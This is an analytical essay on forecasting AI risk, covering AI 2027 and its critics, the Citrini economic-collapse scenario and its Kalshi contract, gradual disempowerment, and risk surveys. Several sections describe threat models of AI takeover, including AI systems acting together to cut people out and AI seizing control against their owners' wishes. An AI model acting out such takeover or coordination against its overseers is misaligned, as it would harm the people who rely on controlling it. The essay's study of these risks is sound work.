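We can learn from few old forecasts because most forecasters never made their claims checkable. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, and even the organisers of prominent forecasting exercises apparently never went back to check the results.

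When people score AI forecasts, the result depends heavily on which forecasts they include. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions and lists one hit among the five it has settled. Those predictions are often extreme, such as Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Neither hit rate measures how well people forecast AI in general.

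People are also more likely to hear about and remember scenarios that proved accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended the new scenario by recalling how well Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had done. Suppose that 100 people write AI scenarios, and each has an independent 3% chance of doing that well by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

AI 2027 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill, because he and his co-authors published it when he was already known for the earlier story. Its good technical record so far makes luck a less convincing explanation. But the people who wrote it also graded it, and two stories with the same lead author are a very small sample.

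### Why the record says less about slow decline

The gradual disempowerment thesis begins with the technical claim that AI will become cheaper or better than people at a wide range of work. People who expected rapid progress have a fairly good record on claims of this kind. The rest of the thesis concerns how employers, governments and the public would respond, and the record on such predictions is weaker.

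Better technical forecasts can't make up for uncertainty about how society would respond. Suppose a reader gives the technical claim a probability of 80%, and thinks the chance of widespread disempowerment if it is true could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. The chance of both is then between 8% and 48%. If further progress persuades the reader to raise the 80% to 95%, the range becomes 9.5% to 57%. It is still very wide because almost all the uncertainty was in the second estimate.

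A poor record in political forecasting is a reason to give wider ranges, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller than people think, because forecasts have missed in both directions. Kokotajlo expected too much AI propaganda, while Tetlock's participants expected slightly too few border changes over 25 years.

The AI Futures Project has partly avoided the problem by stating that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is a sensible way to forecast a technology, but it doesn't work for a slow loss of human influence, because whether people resist that loss is a large part of what a forecast would have to predict.

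## How AI 2027 and the Citrini scenario were read

AI 2027 describes a fast takeover, not a slow decline, but it has prompted the fullest debate about the value of detail in stories about AI. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each helping to build the next, while the United States and China race each other. By 2028 the latest system is far more intelligent than any person, and in the darker of the two endings humanity is extinct by 2035. The Citrini scenario is closer to slow decline. In it, AI takes over office work, and the American economy breaks down over about two years.

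### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they added a more hopeful branch after finishing the grim one. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

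Working forwards in this way helps keep a story coherent, but it may not produce the most likely story, even if the writer picks the most likely development at every step. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone and a 40% chance that they step in. If they leave the companies alone, the most likely outcome has a 30% chance. If they step in, one outcome has a 90% chance. A writer who always picks the more likely development ends up with a story whose probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and misses one whose probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

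AI 2027 presents its scenario as its authors' "best guess", and many readers took this to mean that they expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A mode and a median can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spread the other 50% over later years. The most likely single year is then 2027, but the chance of a later arrival is 80%.

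### Marcus's long shots

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that *AI 2027* reminded him of Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller, because people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He complained that *AI 2027* didn't state how likely other futures were. One of its appendices contained forecasts of when AI would become a superhuman programmer, but these made the story look less likely. All three forecasters (one of them a team) thought it might not happen until much later, even after 2050, and only one was at least 50% confident that it would happen by 2027. Marcus's complaint that the main text never conveys this uncertainty is fair, and the authors' later note partly concedes it.

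Marcus's arithmetic is less convincing. He called the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and supposed that it needed eight, each with a 5% chance. He assumed for simplicity that they were independent, which makes the chance of all eight 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He described 5% as generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that figure and the assumption of independence. An AI system that is very good at AI research would make the next system more likely. If each of the eight steps had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight would be 17%.

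Marcus's multiplication also treats a late step as one that never happens, even though he says that if one of the long shots arrives late, the whole timeline moves back. A takeover in 2040 would therefore count as a failure of the scenario, though it would still be a disaster for people alive then. Technical progress has also kept up most of the scenario's pace so far, which would be surprising if every step had been a one-in-twenty chance.

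His better objection is that the story moves from Agent-1 to Agent-5 by naming breakthroughs, such as a "neuralese" in which AI systems think without words, but doesn't explain how anyone achieves them. In the conjunction experiments, people were more willing to believe an outcome when they were given a cause for it. A breakthrough with a technical name may have the same effect on readers, even if they have learned nothing about whether it will work. This is a reason not to be persuaded by the name, but it doesn't show that the breakthrough is unlikely.

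### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario's supplements include a computer model of when AI will be able to do the coding at an AI company. A computational physicist who went through the code found a serious weakness in it. The model tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In one version, the length starts at 15 minutes and doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is therefore:

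4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The first ten doublings take about 29 months and raise the length of task AI can complete from 15 minutes to 256 hours. Infinitely many more fit into the next 16 months, so on this curve AI can complete tasks of any length within 45 months, whatever length it started from. When somebody changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the simulation's most common date for superhuman coding was still around the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

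The physicist accepted that the formula might still be a good approximation for a year or two. But the forecasters gave this kind of curve roughly a 40% chance, and treated the 10% figure as certain although the result was very sensitive to it. The wide spread of dates in the charts looked like a full account of the uncertainty but left some of it out. Lifland, one of the forecasters, read the criticism before publication, agreed with parts of it and revised the model.

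This episode supports AI 2027's main defence of its method, which is that concrete predictions let people check later who was right, while claims about the future are often too vague for that. An essay that said only that AI progress would keep accelerating could have rested on the same assumption without anyone being able to find it. However, finding the assumption in AI 2027 took a specialist a great deal of unpaid work, and far more people will have read the story than the criticism.

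AI 2027 also says that writing a complete scenario made its authors notice questions they had overlooked, and sometimes realise that a possibility was more or less likely than they had thought. They compare their task to predicting a third world war and call it impossible, but they think it is worth attempting for the same reason that the American military runs war games about Taiwan. It is believable that writing the scenario helped them, but this benefit goes mostly to the writers, because readers don't see the paths the authors tried and abandoned. The authors encouraged readers to write rival scenarios and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes, which would spread the benefit more widely.

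### Forecasts taken from company plans

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a seminar on forecasting, objects to calculating doom at all. He argues that computers give prophets "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". He cites as a precedent *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report that used a computer simulation to support warnings about overpopulation and environmental collapse. He also fears that technical forecasts shut out people who lack the expertise to dispute them, even though the decisions affect everyone.

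The 45-month curve is a good example of what he means. But a story without charts can persuade people too, and it gives them less to check. Recht's argument is a better reason to distrust numbers with hidden assumptions than to avoid numbers altogether.

He also calls scenarios such as AI 2027 "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they intend to build, and investors have given those companies enormous sums to build it. Such scenarios can still be good forecasts, just as someone who has seen the plans for a bridge and knows it is funded can predict the bridge quite well. But the companies' plans don't show how Beijing will react to superhuman AI, which may be one reason why AI 2027 has done better on technology than on politics.

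### AI 2040 and the trouble with true stories

In AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it presents the effects of adopting it as predictions, which makes the story a conditional forecast. If the plan had a 5% chance of being adopted and a 60% chance of working once adopted, the story's probability would be only 3%, but a minister deciding whether to support the plan would mainly want to compare the 60% with the figures for other plans.

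The AI Futures Project also wants detail to make people more sceptical. It recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds. The writer may find this surprisingly hard and conclude that the policy is weaker than it seemed. But an author who likes the policy can still omit awkward outcomes. One reader commented on the day of publication that the story leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, although the public's dislike of them would make this tempting. Such scrutiny probably works better when an opponent of the policy writes the story.

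Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in their book about superintelligence, but they ask readers not to rely on it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's website, they accept that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong. They also think the real future would make a bad story because it will be full of strange, unexplained events that readers wouldn't believe, and they call their own version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Somebody describing the present to an audience in 1925 would have to explain social media and obesity to people who had mostly never driven a car or seen a refrigerator.

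If they are right, readers who reject any future that sounds odd will reject the true one along with many false ones. It doesn't follow that an odd story is more likely to be true. The two writers say that the book's general arguments have to make the case, and that an ending is predictable when almost every path leads to it. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories ending in ruin would be even more convincing than one. That is probably true, but stories by people who already expect ruin can't show how many of the possible paths lead there. The two writers also invite sceptics to write equally detailed stories, which is a better test if somebody neutral judges the results.

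Another opening they sketch is much closer to slow decline. AI gradually spreads through the economy, people keep patching its faults, and things are mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, AI systems become able to cut people out by acting together. The slow part of this version leads to a sudden takeover, which the gradual disempowerment thesis does not require.

### The spiral in the Citrini scenario

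The Citrini scenario is a memo, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, that Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026 and dated 30 June 2028. In the story, companies use AI to replace office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. Workers who lose their jobs, or fear they will be next, spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits. Citrini Research calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

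The memo gives an example of how companies could buy more AI even as their sales fall. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, although it spends four times as much on AI. The memo also explains that a modest loss of jobs could do a lot of harm because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending.

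The damage then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans that assumed their customers would keep renewing subscriptions. Life insurers hold some of those loans, so the losses reach ordinary savers. Lenders also start to doubt whether well-paid professionals can repay their mortgages. Tax revenue falls because the government depends on taxing people's work, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues also emphasise. At the end of the story, unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Voters and legislators still have their power but are using it slowly, and Congress is arguing about how to support those who have lost their incomes.

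The Citrini memo ends by returning to February 2026 and saying that some of the events it describes certainly won't happen. It was meant to prepare readers for an unlikely but severe outcome, and it gives no probability for that outcome.

### What the story did to share prices

American shares fell when markets opened after the Citrini story appeared. According to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, the Dow Jones lost 821 points, DoorDash fell 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

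About the most the evidence supports is that the Citrini scenario partly caused that Monday's falls in share prices. DoorDash and KKR both do badly in the scenario, so their falls fit this explanation well, but IBM, which fell furthest, isn't in it. Investors had also been selling shares in waves for about a year because of other worries about AI, and nobody can test how prices would have moved that day without the scenario.

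Even if the story caused much of the fall, investors needn't have believed it. Suppose they thought share prices would drop by 38% if it came true, and reading it raised their probability of that from 2% to 5%. Prices should then fall by about 1.1% (0.03 × 0.38), even though investors still think the story very unlikely. The increase would be reasonable if they had learned of a real danger they hadn't considered, such as AI agents that always order from the cheapest delivery app. But they could also have made the mistake of responding only to how well the memo was written, and we can't tell which happened from the fall in prices.

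### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the Citrini story appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). It began with current figures showing that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. These would be good objections to a claim that the crisis had begun, but the story set its crisis in 2027 and 2028, and Citrini wrote that the loop had not yet started.

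Citadel Securities' argument about computing power addresses the story's central claim. The firm argued that if companies automate quickly, they will need far more computing power, and its price will rise. Once the computing power for a particular task costs more than a person's wages, companies will stop replacing people at that task. How soon this would slow automation depends on how fast the supply of chips and data centres grows and how efficient AI becomes, and the firm gave no estimate.

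Citadel Securities also accused the Citrini scenario of breaking the rules of national accounting. If a country produces more, somebody must be buying the extra output, so demand can't collapse while measured output rises. This is correct, and the scenario is vague about output. At one point the economy is in recession, and later "the output is still there". But the rule doesn't determine who does the buying. Spending on data centres could replace some household spending, and many people could still lose their jobs. Citadel Securities accepts that labour's share of income could collapse if AI can replace nearly all workers cheaply.

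The rebuttal ends with a list of what a lasting collapse in demand would require: faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from government, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. By the conjunction rule, requiring all of these together makes the collapse look improbable. But these conditions are stronger than the ones in the memo, where unemployment of 10.2% is far from near-total replacement and the government responds late rather than never. A fair critic would have asked how likely the weaker conditions were.

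In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that some economists described a third possibility. Engels' pause was a period in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks Britain and America have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. If AI prolonged it, workers could keep losing ground for decades without the crash that Citrini Research described or the general prosperity that Citadel Securities expected. This outcome is closer than the Citrini scenario to the relative disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues.

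### A price for the story

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, created a contract based on the Citrini scenario. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the contract opened on 25 February 2026 and pays out if official releases before July 2028 show that at least three of five conditions have been met.

| Condition | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
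| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2%, announced on 30 June 2028 |
| The S&P 500 share index more than 30% below its level when the contract began | 38% below an October 2026 peak of about 8,000 |
| House prices down more than 10% in a year in any of six named cities | Down 11% in San Francisco, which is one of the six |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in any quarter | 46% of gross domestic product |
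| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Fears of deflation, but no figure |

The contract would only just pay out if the story came true exactly. Unemployment, house prices and labour's share would meet their conditions, but the unemployment figure appears on the last day that counts, so people who had bet on the crisis could lose their money if it came a few months later. The fall in shares may not qualify, because the contract measures it from February 2026, not from the October peak. A 38% drop from 8,000 leaves the index at 4,960, which is more than 30% below the February level only if that level was above about 7,090.

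Each contract pays $1 if the conditions are met, so a price of 31 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 31%. The price rose from about 10 cents at the start to more than 30 cents by March, by which time people had traded more than $14 million. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a listing of the same contract in a digital wallet, showed 27% on 19 May and 31% in mid-June. Kalshi took the rise as a sign that the threat was "more plausible than some may think". That confuses plausibility with probability, and Kalshi also gains when people trade. The price may somewhat overstate the probability, since investors who fear a crash may pay extra for a contract that would compensate them.

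The price is hard to interpret without knowing how the conditions are related. Suppose each has a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least three is the sum of the chances of exactly three, exactly four and all five:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If each of the five conditions has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least three are met is 5.8%. If they always occur together or not at all, the chance is 20%. The real figure is probably in between, because a deep recession tends to raise unemployment and lower both share and house prices. Some patterns could take it above 20%, but never above a third, because the average number of conditions met is one, and it would be higher if three or more were met over a third of the time.

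A price of 31% is close to that limit, so traders presumably gave at least some of the conditions a better than 20% chance. If all five were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 40% chance to produce that price.

### Whether workers' share has already fallen far enough

One condition has probably been met already. American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department and adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

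Only the first value published for a quarter counts under the contract's rules, so a later revision can't change whether the condition is met. Raw Story's *US reaches grim milestone as workers grab 'slimmest slice' since Great Depression* (2026) dates the data to 3 December. If 49.6% was the department's first figure for the quarter, the condition is met. If an earlier figure was 50% or more, traders will have to wait for another quarter.

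Whether the condition is met also depends on the statistic chosen. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a different official measure, at a record low but still above 50%. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the share of income in nonfarm businesses, which fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. If Kalshi had chosen that series, the condition would still have been some way from being met. In the memo, labor's share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028, much more than the contract requires.

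With one condition met, only two of the other four are needed. If each still has a 20% chance and they are independent, the probability rises from 5.8% to:

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.18

If the remaining four conditions always occur together, the probability stays at 20%. The connection between the conditions therefore mattered a great deal when the contract needed three of five, but matters much less now. The 31% price dates from June, six months before the news about workers' share, so it can't reflect traders' response to that news.

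Meeting this condition is weak evidence for the story. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out in *The false panic over workers declining share of income* (2026) that some of the income that didn't go to wages went to the government, not to companies. Workers' share has also been falling for decades, so it could easily have dropped below 50% without AI.

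Some of the story's incidental details have also come close. In the memo, the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 and the Nasdaq passes 30,000 by October 2026. On 12 October the S&P 500 was at about 7,822 and the Nasdaq 100 at 30,860, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's prediction market gives Bitcoin only a 20% chance of hitting $100k* (2026). But anyone who expected the boom to continue would have predicted similar levels, so these figures hardly help to distinguish a coming crash from continued growth.

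Share prices then fell. Traders cut the chance they gave the S&P 500 of passing 8,000 in 2026 from 72% on 13 October to 6% by 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). But on 8 November, with the index at 7,385, they saw almost no chance of a recession in 2026, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported. This doesn't contradict the memo either, since the memo's recession comes in 2027.

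### What the contract leaves out

None of the five conditions mentions AI. A banking crisis or a war could satisfy three of them while office workers kept their jobs, and the contract would pay out as though the Citrini scenario had happened. Kalshi's description of the scenario includes AI agents replacing middlemen, a crisis in private credit, and protesters outside technology companies, but the conditions include none of these, presumably because they would be harder to settle from official statistics.

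The market also doesn't test the loop, which would require knowing whether companies that lose customers respond by buying more AI and whether those purchases lead to further layoffs. The 31% price combines the chance of this happening with the chance of every other route to three bad statistics, so someone worried specifically about AI can't use it to estimate the risk that worries them.

The contract also doesn't cover a decline without a crash. Labour's share of income could fall by half a percentage point every year until 2060 while unemployment stayed low and house prices rose. Bets on the Citrini scenario would have lost in July 2028, even though workers would go on to lose much of their economic weight.

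## What can be estimated when a risk has no single event

Kalshi chose five official statistics in advance to settle bets on the Citrini scenario. Anyone writing a similar contract on gradual disempowerment would first have to decide several things that the term doesn't specify.

### What the question leaves open

Whoever writes a forecasting question about human influence has to choose a measure of it, such as workers' share of income or how often a policy that most voters want becomes law. They also have to decide whose influence counts, how far it must fall and by what date. A test of irreversibility is harder to write. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, but nobody in 2060 will be able to observe that a loss is permanent. The question would need a substitute, such as whether influence has recovered 20 years later.

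Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by 2060 popular policies will become law only half as often as they do now. If that happens, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the rate will still be that low in 2080, and if it is, a 50% chance that it will never recover. The chance that the rate falls and is still that low in 2080 is then 21%, and the chance that it also never recovers is about 10%. She could honestly report 30%, 21% or about 10% as her probability of gradual disempowerment.

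Her measure also has a flaw, because a government would score perfectly if AI systems had persuaded voters to want whatever it was going to do anyway. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write the gradual disempowerment thesis, described this kind of difficulty in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. Measuring whether people can still advance their interests requires defining what it means for a group to want something, then asking what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Deger Turan, who also helped write the thesis and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

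### What the published figures are about

In the same interview, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80%. By doom he meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed, even if people were still alive. He expects competition to replace humanity with beings that care about growth and little else. His estimate fell to 5 to 10% when Wiblin asked him to suppose he thought a dynamic future full of intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find it beautiful.

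For the sake of argument, he had changed what he counted as bad, but he still expected the same things to happen. The lower figure is also mostly about a different danger, that one dominant power takes lasting control and gets its values wrong.

Neither figure is an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone. Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide the risk between sudden and gradual routes, but Duvenaud gave a total instead. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose influence gradually for a while, and then lose control of AI systems or face some faster takeover.

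Surveys often combine outcomes too. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them said 5% or more. A respondent who thinks extinction is impossible and permanent disempowerment is 5% likely would give the same answer as one who thinks the reverse. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how bad disempowerment must be to count as similar to extinction.

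*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a more detailed attempt, in which 75 researchers assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe, so they are much larger than the scenarios' overall probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a scenario with a 12% share has an overall probability of 1.2%.

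The survey defined a catastrophe broadly enough to include a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One reader pointed out that the definition technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI system would have prevented, had one been built. Some of the scenarios also overlapped. The respondents seem to have known their answers were uncertain, since their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

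Definitions based on lost potential tend to produce high probability estimates. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent explained that people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly, and that small differences in the arrangement could matter enormously. The respondent had given a 65% probability to outcomes they expected many colleagues to put at 10%. Two people could differ by that much while expecting the same events.

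### Whether some people would keep their power

The main dispute about the thesis also centres on whose influence counts. Several sceptics who work on AI safety accept that most people could lose their wages and much of their political weight, but they doubt that everybody would.

Suppose AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Workers would lose their wages, but the income from automated companies would still go to their owners, and AI systems could invest it for them. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose control. They would have selfish reasons to act on the answer and would be few enough to make agreements with one another. So the sceptics think the story either ends with a small group of people in charge or depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. One of them guesses that a future in which every human loses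 power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those two outcomes.

Duvenaud replies that legal ownership may not protect people for long. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He isn't sure that the property rights of a few people would survive in a vast machine economy that they don't understand and contribute nothing to. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep at least a small share of the income.

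As another critic has objected, kings are a weaker example than they seem because they lost power partly through force and the threat of it. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. Later monarchs who gave way peacefully knew what could happen to those who resisted. The aristocracy is a better comparison, but its members and their rivals were all human, so it shows only that wealth can move from one group of people to another.

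On the value of good advice, Duvenaud argues in the 80,000 Hours transcript that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. He also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI systems for themselves and give the public versions that won't help organise an effective protest. This is a believable way for the public to lose power, but it doesn't explain how the people running the government would lose theirs, which is what the sceptics doubt.

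Defenders of the thesis also argue that leaders often serve the institutions they nominally run, since a chief executive who stops pursuing profit may soon be replaced. If AI systems were loyal to the company rather than to anyone in it, the company could go on competing with nobody in control. Sceptics reply that directors and shareholders would notice and vote to keep their power. The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". An AI system that does what its developer wants could still make everyone worse off by helping its developer compete, whereas one that carried out humanity's considered wishes presumably would not.

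The definition of disempowerment affects both its probability and which measures might prevent it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that most people lose nearly all their influence. If that happens, there is an 80% chance that a small group of people ends up in charge, a 15% chance that AI systems take over against their owners' wishes, and a 5% chance that nobody is in control even though the AI systems follow instructions. The probability of disempowerment is then 20% if it means that most people lose their influence, 4% if it means that everyone does, and 1% if it means that everyone does and cases of misaligned AI are excluded. Most readers would worry about the 20%, and the distinction may matter little to someone with no shares and no seat in government. It matters for prevention because a law that limits how much of the economy one company can own might help keep a small group from taking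 charge but do little to stop AI systems from taking over.

The dispute also shows that the later steps in a story of decline need the closest reading. Both sides can accept the early steps, in which AI takes over work and wages fall. The doubtful steps are those in which owners lose control of their wealth and leaders who can see what is happening fail to stop it. A writer can cover these in a single sentence, such as "by 2041 the cabinet approved whatever its systems recommended." After thirty pages about automated ministries, readers may accept that sentence as the natural next step, even though it doesn't explain why a prime minister who had been warned let it happen.

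More detail would help if it were about that step. The sceptics complained that the thesis was too abstract and asked for concrete examples. A writer could describe what the prime minister's AI adviser told her, what she could have done about it, what the downsides would have been and why she decided against it. If no version of the scene is believable, the writer has found a weak step that was hard to see in the more general sentence.

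### How little debate changed people's estimates

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people to see whether finding the steps they disagreed on would help them agree more about the overall risk. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" participants, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds most.

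Neither group moved far towards the other. Even one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much evidence it would take to close the gap. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Four independent findings, each four times as likely if it is coming, would be slightly more than enough. But few events before 2030 would be that informative about 2100, and the two groups might not agree on how informative they were.

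The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline, which was whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So a large part of the disagreement was about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. A question about "AI risk" that didn't specify an outcome and a deadline would not have shown this. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen people because they disagreed.

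*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI made on a popular podcast, notes that months of discussion in this kind of exercise produced little convergence. It finds that the disagreements are mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. That may be less true of disagreements about slow decline, since Duvenaud's estimate fell by at least 60 percentage points when only his idea of a good future changed.

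### One causal link, estimated in three ways

If estimates of the whole risk are ambiguous and hard to change, estimating parts of it may be more useful. A forecaster can give a range for an indicator at a certain date, the probability that it crosses a threshold, or the probability of one event given another. Each of these leaves something out, as can be seen with one link in the thesis, that governments listen less to voters when they need less tax from workers.

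If a country raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on work, an economist might give an 80% chance that this share will be between 25% and 58% in 2045, with a median of 45%. A range suits a slow change because the change could be of any size, and the economist can later check how far off the forecast was. But the forecast doesn't measure how much influence voters will have. The share could fall because the government replaced part of its income tax with a carbon tax, which need not reduce voters' influence.

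The economist might also give a 15% chance that the share will be below 30% in 2045. This is easier to use, because a minister can compare it with the probability at which a new policy becomes worthwhile. But it treats 31% and 58% as the same result, although 31% is almost the same as 29%. One bad year could also push the share below 30% for a few months, so the question should probably require it to stay there for several years. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, because 30% has no special importance in the thesis.

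To test the link itself, which neither estimate does, the economist has to estimate how likely popular policies are to become law at least a quarter less often in 2055 than today, first if the tax share is below 30% in 2045 and then if it isn't. Suppose the answers are 35% and 20%. If taxes explain the whole 15-point difference, it is the economist's estimate of how much the change in taxes matters. Taxes might not explain all of it, because a government that already ignores its voters may find it easier to change the tax system. Only one of the two answers can ever be tested, since the 2045 share will either be below 30% or it won't.

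A conditional probability also leaves out how likely the condition is, so the estimates are more useful together. The overall chance that voters lose this much influence is:

0.15 × 0.35 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.2225

Without the link between taxes and voters' influence, the chance that voters lose influence would be 20% whatever happened to taxes, so the link adds only about two percentage points. A story in which the tax share falls and voters then lose influence has a probability of about 5%, so most of the 22% comes from other futures. If faster automation raised the chance of the fall in the tax share from 15% to 60%, the overall figure would be 29%, and the link would account for nine points of it. The difference between 22% and 29% therefore comes from different assumptions about automation.

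Duvenaud is wary of relying on statistics such as the employment rate, because they may turn out to be the wrong thing to ask about. He would rather predict future newspaper headlines. In 2025 he and colleagues were working on language models trained only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930. They could test a forecasting method by checking how much probability it gave to real headlines from 1940, then use the same method with a current model to predict headlines from 2035. But any particular headline is improbable, as any detailed story is, so the method could only show which headlines are more likely than others. It would also rely on data from decades when every economy needed human workers.

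### Stories written by one group and priced by another

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from events that have never happened. For example, the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day and wind speed.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for catastrophes involving AI. An agency writes a detailed story about one. A separate group of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also track real events and revise their estimates of those. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes the result with the story, and writes another story.

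Long-range stories of AI-driven decline are meant to find risks that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second, where somebody can estimate its probability.

Their model represents the effect of a risk up to time t as:

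X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N)

The first term is a steady trend of α a year. The second is random variation around that trend. The terms in brackets are the losses from N sudden catastrophes, which occur λ times a year on average and cause an average loss of ξ each. The expected loss from catastrophes is therefore λ × ξ a year.

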